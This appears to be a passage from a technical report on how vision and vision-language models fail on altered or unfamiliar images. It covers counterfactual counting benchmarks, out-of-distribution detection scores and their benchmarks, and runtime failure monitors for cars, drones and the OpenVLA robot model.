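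Models that improve on this test may have learned to look more carefully, or they may have learned the test itself, which has been public since May 2025. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) shows how narrow an improvement can be. It trained two small Qwen models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their accuracy on the altered animals in Vo and colleagues' benchmark rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, but gains on the other subjects were smaller and less consistent. Both models could already count the legs almost perfectly in a version of the test without a misleading usual answer.

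A newer set of pictures gives worse results than the old benchmark. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 554 pairs of pictures that differ in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Most counts are small, so ordinary difficulty with counting has little effect. The team tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In about 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the usual count.

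Accuracy on normal pictures poorly predicted accuracy on altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones, where the smaller open model Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%. Models also wrongly gave the usual count more often when a part had been removed, as on a three-legged animal (about two thirds of the time), than when parts had been added (22% to 36%).

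Twenty-five people judged each altered picture, and their majority answer was right 97.5% of the time. One person would probably score lower. In Vo and colleagues' study, people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. Many of that study's pictures were harder, with small logos on cars or a whole board to count.

### Attempts to correct the usual count

Alzahrani and colleagues also looked for what triggered the failures. Replacing the animal's name in the question with "animal" made almost no difference, so the models must have recognized the animal from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some images had been digitally altered. Switching on reasoning added an average of 3.8 points for the four open models tested that way.

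The researchers examined two models internally and found that the parts to be counted had received more attention (the weight the network gives to each patch of the picture) when the answer was right. When they artificially increased that weight in the 14 open models, accuracy rose by 3.3 points. This gain shows that some visual evidence went unused, but it is an upper estimate because the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model and located the parts with hand-drawn boxes, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

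None of these measures comes close to closing the 42-point gap. Reasoning had little effect, so switching it off probably doesn't explain most of the difference between this test and ByteDance's figures, although reasoning may help the large commercial models more than it helped the open ones. These tests don't cover the strongest models of autumn 2026. The available evidence suggests that models have improved a great deal since 2025 but can still give the usual answer when shown an altered picture that is new to them.

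Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored much lower on Lan and colleagues' own pictures, between 17.8% and 31.3%. These scores don't show how common such failures are, because the test was built to be hard. The researchers generated candidate pictures and questions automatically, kept those that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong, and then had people check them.

It does show that different models share weaknesses, since the other five models were not used in the selection. One group of pictures puts an unexpected object in a familiar scene, such as a toaster in place of a laboratory microscope. A model passes only if it answers four yes-or-no questions correctly, two about the original scene and two about the altered one. Random answers would pass 1 time in 16, or 6.3%, but the six models averaged 4.2%.

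Another group of questions is about things the picture can't show, such as the contents of a closed box, so the right answer is always "unknown". Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 58% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 11%. Otherwise comparable models evidently differ a great deal in how often they answer "unknown" when the evidence is missing.

### Pictures that people don't post online

Many scientific instruments produce kinds of images that almost never appear online. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) studied infrared images of prostate tissue. Each pixel records how strongly the tissue absorbs ten wavelengths of infrared light, which depends on the tissue's chemistry. Pathologists normally stain this tissue pink and purple and look at it under a microscope.

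The team photographed the same tissue sections both ways and trained a ResNet-50 on each set to detect tumors, repeating the experiment with 15 different divisions of the patients. On new patients, the network trained on stained tissue had an accuracy of 83.9% and an AUROC of 0.908. The network trained on infrared images had an accuracy of 76.4% and an AUROC of 0.830.

The infrared images contained the necessary information. Another network could convert them into artificial stained images, and a classifier trained on those reached 83.2%. The conversion used only the infrared image of each new section, so whatever helped the classifier must already have been in that image. Converting stained images to infrared often failed, which suggests that infrared holds information that the stain doesn't show.

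The infrared network had instead learned a rule that was too simple. When the researchers averaged out all the spatial detail, leaving only ten values per image, and retrained the network, its accuracy changed by less than half a point. The same treatment lowered the stained-tissue network's accuracy by more than 20 points. Average absorption already separates most tumors from healthy tissue, so learning shapes and textures could improve the infrared network's training performance only a little. But a small tumor barely changes the average, and the infrared network was especially poor at detecting tumors that filled little of the image.

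This study doesn't test web-trained models, because its main networks were trained from scratch. It shows that a standard method can work well on familiar kinds of picture and poorly on another kind, even with training data from the right domain. Oh and colleagues argue that years of selection on everyday photographs have shaped the field's networks and training methods to suit them. Their evidence for this is thin, since they compared only two kinds of image of one organ, but their results are consistent with it. More than a dozen general methods for making networks more robust, most of them developed on ordinary photographs, raised infrared accuracy by no more than 4 points. Combining the infrared images with their artificial stained versions raised it by 8.3 points.

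The weakness would have been easy to miss without the matched stained images, because an accuracy of 76% looks acceptable until it is compared with how much better a network can do on the same tissue. The infrared network's confidence was also further from its accuracy than the stained-tissue network's was, and all eleven methods tested for flagging unreliable predictions worked less well on infrared than on stained tissue.

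## Detecting unfamiliar images from a classifier's own outputs

A wrong label does less harm if a detector flags the image as unfamiliar before anyone acts on the label. The detectors that are easiest to add need no extra sensors or retraining, because they use numbers the classifier already produces. Researchers have proposed dozens of these since 2016, and some do very well on standard tests. Li and colleagues argue that nearly all share a fault that better formulas can't remove.

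### From a score to an alarm

Most of this research concerns new-class shift, in which the picture shows something that isn't among the classifier's labels. A detector computes an OOD score $S(x)$ for each picture and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that runs about 40 detection methods on the same test pictures, write the rule as

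$$G(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (unfamiliar)} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ 0 \text{ (familiar)} & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

A lower threshold flags more unfamiliar pictures but also more familiar ones. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that a random unfamiliar picture gets a higher score than a random familiar one.

A working system must use one threshold, so papers also report FPR@95, the false-alarm rate at the threshold that detects 95% of unfamiliar pictures. If a threshold flags 950 of 1,000 unfamiliar pictures and 600 of 1,000 familiar ones, the FPR@95 is 60%. Li and colleagues use the same name for the share of unfamiliar pictures that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar pictures pass. The two figures can differ for the same detector, although its AUROC stays the same. Their version is closer to what a developer can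 do in practice, since setting the threshold requires only familiar pictures.

### Four scores

The oldest score is the classifier's confidence with the sign reversed, usually called maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k$$

It is high when no label gets a large share of the probability. Energy uses the logits before softmax turns them into shares:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

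An image's energy is the negative log of the sum of its exponentiated logits. That log is always slightly above the largest logit, so energy is high when every logit is low, which means the image contains little evidence for any label.

Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier gives one picture logits of 6 and 1, and another picture logits of 2 and −3. Its confidence in "cat" is 99.3% for both, because the gap between the logits is 5 each time. But the log of the sum of the logits' exponentials, which is the negative of the energy, is 6.007 for the first picture and 2.007 for the second, so energy distinguishes the two pictures.

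Both scores fail on the aeroplane from the first section. Its tail fin gave it logits of 6 and 1, and if an ordinary cat gets the same logits, nothing computed from them can tell the two apart. Unfamiliar pictures are also not guaranteed to have low logits. The usual training loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label, and adding the same constant to every logit leaves it unchanged. Training therefore does not directly control the overall level of the logits, which is what energy measures. Energy helps when unfamiliar pictures produce lower logits, as they often do.

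The other two scores use the features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before the logits. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture's features $h(x)$ are from the nearest class average $\mu_c$:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the features usually vary within a class. A feature that is off by 5 adds 25 to the score if it typically varies by 1, but only 0.25 if it typically varies by 10.

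Nearest-neighbour distance compares the picture with individual training pictures instead of class averages:

$$S_{\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert \hat h(x) - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $\hat h(x)$ is the image's feature vector scaled to length 1, and $\hat h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest such vector from the training set. The score is high if fewer than $k$ training images have similar features. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, this method doesn't assume that each class forms a single oval cluster, but it requires storing the features of many training images.

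### Why these scores can miss a dog

Confidence measures how strongly the classifier favors one known label over the others, and distance measures how unusual an image's features are. Li and colleagues point out that neither is the probability that the image came from a different distribution. The scores work because they often correlate with that probability, but they can still flag familiar images and miss unfamiliar ones.

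Many ImageNet photographs show several objects from its list of labels, so a classifier trained on ImageNet should be unsure which label to give them, even though they are in-distribution. Li and colleagues compared these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a test set of objects outside the list. Scores based on the logits separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures match no ImageNet label, but the classifiers were about as confident on them as on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and the scores did no better than guessing at telling the two apart.

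In their clearest experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplane, cat and truck classes from CIFAR-10. It labelled 95% of new pictures from those classes correctly. But when they tested it on dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance, because the dogs' features almost completely overlapped with the cats'.

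The network may use fur or a face to tell a cat from a truck, and dogs have both. A dog is an unusually hard test for a network with only three classes, but Li and colleagues found the same kind of overlap in a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

They also tested 14 larger networks on three sets of unfamiliar pictures. A confidence threshold that let 95% of ImageNet pictures pass also let 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones pass on average. Equivalent thresholds on energy and the other scores based on logits each let more than 60% of the unfamiliar pictures pass.

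### Missing features and irrelevant ones

A distance score can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because the score uses it poorly. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones using the features of both. A real detector has no unfamiliar pictures to learn from. If even the oracle can't separate the two groups, the researchers treat the remaining error as irreducible because the features are indistinguishable.

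The oracle can only take a weighted sum of the features, so a more flexible classifier might find a difference it misses. The oracle's error is a reasonable estimate of what the features lack, but not a proven limit.

The oracle made substantial errors on difficult test sets, and ordinary Mahalanobis distance did considerably worse. Much of the gap between them came from irrelevant features. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which features vary most, and kept whichever number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) worked best for each set of unfamiliar pictures. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

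A rough calculation shows why extra features can make unfamiliar pictures harder to detect. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each measured in units of its usual variation. The squared distance of a familiar picture then averages 512, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$. If an unfamiliar picture is unusual in only one feature, by five units, its squared distance is about 25 higher. That is less than one standard deviation, so the picture is hard to notice. If the score used only 32 features, including the relevant one, the standard deviation would be 8, and the same increase would be easy to notice.

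A developer would need to know which 32 directions to keep, but the best choice depends on which unfamiliar pictures turn up, and nobody knows that in advance. Directions chosen to detect the objects in ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and the plants in iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, found the same gap with different methods. Its 19 settings included scanned documents and text as well as photographs. A linear classifier given labelled unfamiliar examples separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, but no detector that learned from familiar examples alone closed the gap.

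### Training on examples of outliers

If the difficulty is that the network has never had to separate known classes from anything else, developers can show it other things during training. In outlier exposure, the network learns its usual task from one collection, $D_{\text{in}}$, and also learns to spread its probability evenly over a second collection, $D_{\text{out}}$, which contains none of the known classes:

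$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

$K$ is the number of classes and $\alpha$ sets how much the outliers count. For the aeroplane with 99.3% confidence in "cat", the second term is 2.51. It falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the network gives cat and dog 50% each, so training lowers confidence on such pictures. Hein and colleagues used random noise in a similar way, which helped with house numbers but much less with everyday objects.

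Li and colleagues used photographs of 597 other kinds of object as outliers and found that the method improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most kinds of unfamiliar picture, but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs. The network also became worse at recognizing its own classes when their appearance changed, and its accuracy fell by more than 10% on tests that included blurred, foggy and noisy pictures. Training a network to be unsure about a wide range of pictures may well make it unsure about altered pictures of its own classes, such as a truck in fog.

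The loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures is less clear. Zhang and colleagues measured a fall from 95.1% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and losses of under a point on two larger sets. Li and colleagues, who used Zhang's code and outlier photographs, call the loss significant, but the published averages suggest it is small. The stronger objection to outlier exposure is therefore the harm under fog and blur.

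Developers can also add a label for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, since they resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. Like the rest of curation, the extra label covers only the kinds of outlier that somebody has collected.

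### Ensembles, larger models and models of the data

Another approach is to train several networks and flag images on which they disagree. Their disagreement is meant to show how little the training data settle the answer. Li and colleagues object that the networks disagree about which known label to give. As the training data grow, the networks should come to agree, and with unlimited data they would agree on every image, including unfamiliar ones. In their experiment, a statistical approximation of such an ensemble became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the amount of familiar training data increased.

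That experiment varied only a network's last layer, a linear classifier with three classes on top of fixed features. With enough data, only one setting of such a layer works well. The argument is weaker for whole networks, because even unlimited pictures from the training distribution determine a network's answers only for the kinds of picture in that distribution. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 that were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures but gave different labels to half of the pictures in ObjectNet. Such disagreement could flag some unfamiliar pictures, but Li and colleagues are still right that it is unreliable, since every copy might label a dog as a cat.

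Larger networks with more varied training data learn more features, which can separate more kinds of unfamiliar images from familiar ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, detection improved only slowly as networks and training data grew. With the largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the oracle still had an error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical score did worse.

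Some apparent gains from scale arise because models have already trained on the images that the test treats as unfamiliar. In a comparison of 54 models, those first trained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detection on ImageNet-OOD, although they were hardly more accurate at ordinary classification. The pictures in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already trained on them.

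Generative models seem better suited to the task because they estimate $p(x)$, how likely a picture is under the training distribution. But the quantity a detector needs is

$$p(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x)}$$

when unfamiliar pictures are rare, and the numerator depends on what the unfamiliar pictures are like. Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers instead of pictures. Familiar numbers come from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers flags whatever is far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far out on the negative side, flags larger numbers first and reaches 0.92, the best possible.

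The wrong model is the better detector only because the unfamiliar numbers are on the right. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the accurate model would still score 0.86. Someone who doesn't know where unfamiliar numbers will fall would reasonably choose the accurate model. The example still proves that a better model of the familiar data can be a worse detector, which is what Li and colleagues needed to show.

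The same thing happened with real pictures. Mahalanobis distance amounts to a generative model of the features, with a bell curve for each class. Replacing its measured $\Sigma$ step by step with a cruder one that treats all directions alike steadily worsened the model's fit to ImageNet but improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD. An image-generating diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist pictures reasonably well but failed badly on textures, because it could often reconstruct them from noisy copies despite never having trained on them.

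Detecting unfamiliar images is hard partly because someone has to decide which differences count. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is could rate every dog as about 100 times less likely than any cat, and therefore more unfamiliar, even though both belong in the collection. To avoid this, someone has to specify that only differences in species matter.

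### Results on a common benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested how often these scores fail on two groups of unfamiliar images: "near" images, which are hard to tell from the familiar ones, and "far" images, which are easier. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the near group shows other everyday objects, and the far group includes digits, textures and scenery. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives AUROC and includes ASH, a later method that removes a network's weaker activations and rescales the rest before computing a score.

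| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.825 | 0.909 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.619 | 0.747 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
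| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.848 | 0.890 | – | – |

ASH does best on far out-of-distribution images with ImageNet but has the worst results in the table on CIFAR-10. Nearest-neighbour distance is strong on CIFAR-10 but does worse than plain confidence on near out-of-distribution images with ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every setting. A developer who chose a score by its results on small images like those in CIFAR-10 could easily pick one that works poorly on large images like those in ImageNet.

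In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) looked for a pattern in these reversals by comparing 22 scores on four collections of small images. For convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit were among the best scores on unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, while scores based on distances and angles between features became more competitive as the images grew less familiar. For a vision transformer, the best scores often measured how well the main directions in the training features could reconstruct a new image's features.

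The best-performing scores also varied with the geometry of the features, such as how tightly each class clusters. The researchers measured this geometry on familiar pictures alone and used it to predict a shortlist of about eight scores for a new network. For one family of convolutional networks, the performance gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap from always using the strongest single score. But on 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well, and even with a good shortlist, the developer still has to choose which score to use.

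Their comparison also shows that some of the poor results for Mahalanobis distance in the table look fundamental but come from details of the calculation. Rescaling every feature list to the same length improved the score in 93% of cases for the convolutional network and 61% for the transformer. With ImageNet, the rescaled version was the best score in 34% of cases, and the original in 6%. Rescaling can't, however, supply a difference between cats and dogs that the network never learned.

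### How the choice of test pictures changes the results

Zhang and colleagues labeled the ImageNet test sets "near" or "far" by how hard they were to detect, so the low scores on near pictures partly result from the labeling. They sorted the CIFAR-100 test sets by content instead, and those results show that pictures that look very different to a person aren't always easier for a network to detect. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.803 on near pictures and 0.778 on far ones.

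Mistakes in a test set can make a detector look better or worse than it is. Some older sets of unfamiliar pictures contain visible traces of resizing, which a detector can pick up regardless of what the pictures show. Zhang and colleagues dropped these sets, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept one, a resized collection of scenes called LSUN, so some of their rankings may partly reflect the traces. Other sets include pictures labeled unfamiliar that actually show known objects, and a detector is marked wrong for correctly treating them as familiar. Balachandran reports that Bitterwolf and colleagues found such pictures in widely used ImageNet tests in 2023, and that they made up more than half of some sets.

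Balachandran made a similar error and traced its cause. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, which is worse than guessing. The test treated office memos as unfamiliar, but the network had trained on memos, and the detector had also used them to learn what familiar documents look like. It therefore correctly rated them as very familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC on the same class was 0.911. A check of 24 pairs of standard image collections raised one warning, for a pair that is hard to separate, so this mistake is probably rare in published benchmarks.

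Findings about outlier exposure have also changed with the benchmark. The first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), concluded that extra outlier pictures seemed unnecessary, because UDG, the best method that used them, beat nearest-neighbour distance only on near pictures for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues later noted that the outliers in that version shared categories with the test pictures, which should have given the methods that used them an unfair advantage. In the corrected benchmark, outlier exposure nevertheless beats all the other methods in the table on near pictures, while UDG loses to nearest-neighbour distance on near pictures for CIFAR-10. The early conclusion may therefore have reflected UDG's performance more than the usefulness of outlier pictures.

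In standard tests, the familiar pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so a detector can do well by flagging anything that looks odd. But any outdoor camera will also take odd-looking pictures of familiar things. Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test that also counted blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes as familiar, and all the current methods struggled with it. For example, a blurry picture of a dog should still be labeled "dog", but many detectors flag it because of the blur.

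### Comparing a picture with words

Detectors built on CLIP avoid part of Li and colleagues' objection. Because CLIP learned from web captions, its features had to distinguish far more than the classes on any one list, almost certainly including cats and dogs. The simplest detector of this kind, MCM, matches a picture with the names of the known classes and applies softmax to the similarities. NegLabel adds thousands of words that are unrelated to the known classes. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, give its score as

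$$F(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{\cos(h, e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{\cos(h, e_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(h, e_j^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $h$ is CLIP's feature vector for the picture, $e_i$ its vector for the name of a known class, and $e_j^-$ its vector for an unrelated word. The cosine measures how well the picture and a word match, and $\tau$ controls how much the best matches dominate. $F$ is the share of the total match that comes from known classes, so a low value marks a picture as unfamiliar.

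Xu and colleagues found two ways this goes wrong on familiar pictures. A single unrelated word can match better than the right one, as when a picture of a triceratops matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns. Many weak matches can also add up to more than the right one. If 2,000 unrelated words contribute 0.3 each and the right name contributes 500, the unrelated words total 600 and $F$ falls to 0.45.

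Their own method, InterNeg, chooses its words by comparing them with 16 training pictures per class instead of with the class names. While it runs, it also turns pictures that look clearly unfamiliar into new artificial "words" and uses these to judge later pictures. With ImageNet as the familiar set, the AUROC on near and far pictures was as follows.

| Detector | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.601 | 0.848 |
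| NegLabel | 0.752 | 0.949 |
| InterNeg | 0.822 | 0.967 |

These are Xu and colleagues' own results, and the improvement over NegLabel on near pictures is large. But Zhang and colleagues had already reached 0.822 on near pictures and 0.961 on far ones with a ResNet-50 and no language model, by combining ASH with a training method that mixes distorted copies of each picture. When the unfamiliar pictures are near, InterNeg also misjudges about 65% of one group at a threshold where it judges 95% of the other correctly.

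Most of InterNeg's gain comes from the artificial words it adds as it runs. On four older sets of unfamiliar pictures, choosing better words raised the AUROC only from 0.942 to 0.946, and adding the artificial words raised it to 0.974. A detector that learns as it runs could do worse in use, where unfamiliar pictures are much rarer than in a test. Xu and colleagues tried mixtures with up to 1,000 familiar pictures for each unfamiliar one, and InterNeg still beat the best earlier method of this kind.

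With CLIP, a test image counts as "unfamiliar" if none of the listed names fits it, even though the model was probably trained on many similar images. This suits a shop's camera that should ignore everything except the shop's own products. It helps less with images that are rare online, such as the infrared images of prostate tissue, because CLIP may have no useful features or words for them.

### What an imperfect alarm is worth

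A score that measures the wrong quantity can still be useful if it is related to the right one. For example, Li and colleagues found that a threshold on maximum softmax probability that flags 5% of familiar pictures also flags an average of 33.5% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of 100,000 pictures are unfamiliar, that threshold would flag 335 of the 1,000 unfamiliar pictures, along with 4,950 familiar ones. Picking the same number of pictures at random would find only about 53 unfamiliar ones.

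A person would have to check about 16 flagged pictures to find one that is unfamiliar. This is worthwhile if missing an unfamiliar picture is worse than doing 16 checks, as it easily might be in a hospital. If only one picture in 100,000 is unfamiliar, as with the snowy signs in the first section, the same alarm requires about 15,000 checks for each one it finds, which few organizations could manage.

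Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on predicted probabilities were the best at picking out familiar pictures that the classifier had labelled wrongly. A detection benchmark may count those pictures as false alarms, but a user would want to know about them. Plain confidence is therefore better at catching wrong labels, whatever their cause, than its AUROC on unfamiliar pictures suggests.

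The average catch rate also doesn't show that the alarm misses some kinds of pictures far more often than others. The striped textures scored much like ordinary ImageNet pictures, so a threshold that flags 5% of familiar pictures would flag roughly 5% of the textures. An alarm that catches a third of unfamiliar pictures overall can miss nearly every picture of one kind, and it would keep missing them if that kind appeared on a road or in a clinic.

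## Runtime monitors for cars and robots, and what follows an alarm

A runtime monitor, software that checks a system while it operates, is more useful to a car if it predicts mistakes, especially harmful ones, than if it only detects unfamiliar pictures. Classifiers get some familiar pictures wrong and many unfamiliar ones right. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would therefore be a poor safeguard, because it would miss some mistakes and sometimes make the car react when nothing was wrong.

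### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ is the correct one. A perfect monitor accepts everything in $D_f$ and rejects everything else. Two classifiers trained on the same pictures can make different mistakes and so need different monitors, even though a picture's distance from the training data is the same for both.

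This definition also avoids having to decide where "unfamiliar" begins. One classifier in the study was right on 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when the researchers doubled the pictures' brightness, 55.2% when they tripled it and 37.9% when they quadrupled it. A monitor that rejected every picture at double brightness would discard about four correct answers for each error it prevented.

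The researchers then calculated how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would catch. They used 27 test sets and two networks, and simulated the detector from the known source of each picture. When the unfamiliar pictures showed new classes, every rejection was justified because no available label was right. Yet in at least half of these tests, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar pictures. It missed more when the unfamiliar pictures were blurred, brightened or altered to cause errors, and it also rejected many correct answers.

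The share of missed errors would presumably be much larger in ordinary use, where unfamiliar pictures are rarer than in these tests. If 1 picture in 100 shows a new class and the classifier gets 6.3% of the others wrong, it makes 100 errors on new classes and about 624 on familiar ones in 10,000 pictures. The perfect detector misses the errors on familiar classes, which are 86% of the total.

Later work has adopted this standard. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, whatever their source. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns landing aircraft by camera, treats answers as right if they are accurate enough. This suits tasks such as estimating a position, where no answer is exactly right.

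### From a wrong answer to an accident

Many of a vision system's errors are harmless. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone that could fail to detect an unfamiliar bird far away or a tree nearby. A classifier test would count each failure as one miss, but only missing the tree is likely to cause a collision. A monitor therefore needs information from the rest of the system, such as the drone's speed and planned path.

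Errors on the road also come in runs. Training programs shuffle pictures from many trips and kinds of weather, but a car usually drives through one kind of weather on a single trip. If the software misses a pedestrian in one frame because of fog, it will probably miss her in the next. The car may tolerate a single missed frame but not twenty in a row, and a monitor has to distinguish the two cases early enough to act.

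A moving robot always has to do something, so it can't just decline to answer as a classifier can. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues conclude that engineers should design the monitor and the fallback actions together. They also suggest that a robot should, where possible, stay within conditions it has data for, for example by avoiding sharp maneuvers that its training flights didn't include.

### Predicting when a detector will miss a person

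Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor for one harmful error, failing to detect a person. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on photographs from COCO, labeled each photograph unsafe if YOLOv8 missed anyone in it, and trained the monitor on about 58,000 of these examples.

The monitor combines YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general image model trained on unlabeled pictures. Two small networks turn these features into two vectors of 64 numbers each, and are trained so that the vectors point in similar directions for safe photographs and different directions for unsafe ones. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Two random vectors in 64 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so an input that neither model can handle should set off the alarm by default.

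The researchers set a threshold that rejects 5% of safe photographs and tested it on 2,693 new ones. YOLOv8 detected 64.3% of the people in all the photographs, and 84.5% of those in the photographs that the monitor accepted. When three standard OOD scores, including nearest-neighbor distance, were used instead of the monitor, the detection rate rose only to about 65%. Their AUROC for separating unsafe photographs from safe ones was between 0.52 and 0.55, compared with 0.929 for the new monitor. Most of the photographs in which YOLOv8 misses someone are probably ordinary scenes with small or half-hidden people, so an OOD score has nothing unfamiliar to detect.

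The comparison favors the new monitor because it was trained on labeled failures and the OOD scores were not. A version with the same labels and features but an ordinary small network in place of the angle reached 83.7%, so the angle itself contributed little. Rejecting a photograph also doesn't detect the people in it, so the car still needs some other way to avoid them.

The monitor helped much less with unfamiliar pictures. On six other sets, including sketches, tattoos and bad weather, it raised the average share of people detected from 29.1% to 34.2%. For bad weather alone, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion also gives a figure of about 85% for new kinds of picture, but its own results contradict this. The monitor's AUROC on the six sets was still 0.803, so the threshold may be much of the problem, as with the X-ray classifiers that missed edema at Stanford. The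 researchers had set the monitor's threshold on ordinary photographs.

Running DINO alongside YOLOv8 also takes time. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay, but they suggest checking only every few frames of a video.

### Warning signs inside a robot model

Some newer robots have no separate detector to monitor. OpenVLA, for example, is a single network with seven billion weights that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot arm movements. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tests whether the network's internal activations change shortly before it fails.

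Researchers ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, 20 times each. It succeeded in 57 of the 100 attempts with normal pictures, but only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of each picture. The simulated objects and the instructions were the same, so the change in the pictures caused the drop. The researchers recorded the activations in one layer at each step and fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to recognize the steps just before a failure.

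Within the failed attempts where the rectangle covered part of the camera image, the best probe separated the last 15 steps before failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A simpler monitor, which measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied when the image moved slightly, scored 0.496, no better than guessing. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead, the best probe scored 0.689.

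The 0.972 is probably too high. The researchers fitted and tested the probe on separate runs of the same tasks from the same starting positions, so it may partly recognize a run it has already been fitted to. Some failed attempts end only when time runs out, and a probe could predict those by detecting that the task has gone on too long. In a control with altered colors, all 100 attempts succeeded, which is hard to explain when 43 failed with normal pictures.

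A high AUROC also didn't prevent frequent warnings. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from normal runs and started a warning only after two consecutive steps above it. The best probe still averaged 3.32 warnings per attempt with normal pictures. Some may have been correct, since many of those attempts fail anyway, but an operator who received three warnings in every attempt would soon ignore them.

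### Why most alarms are false

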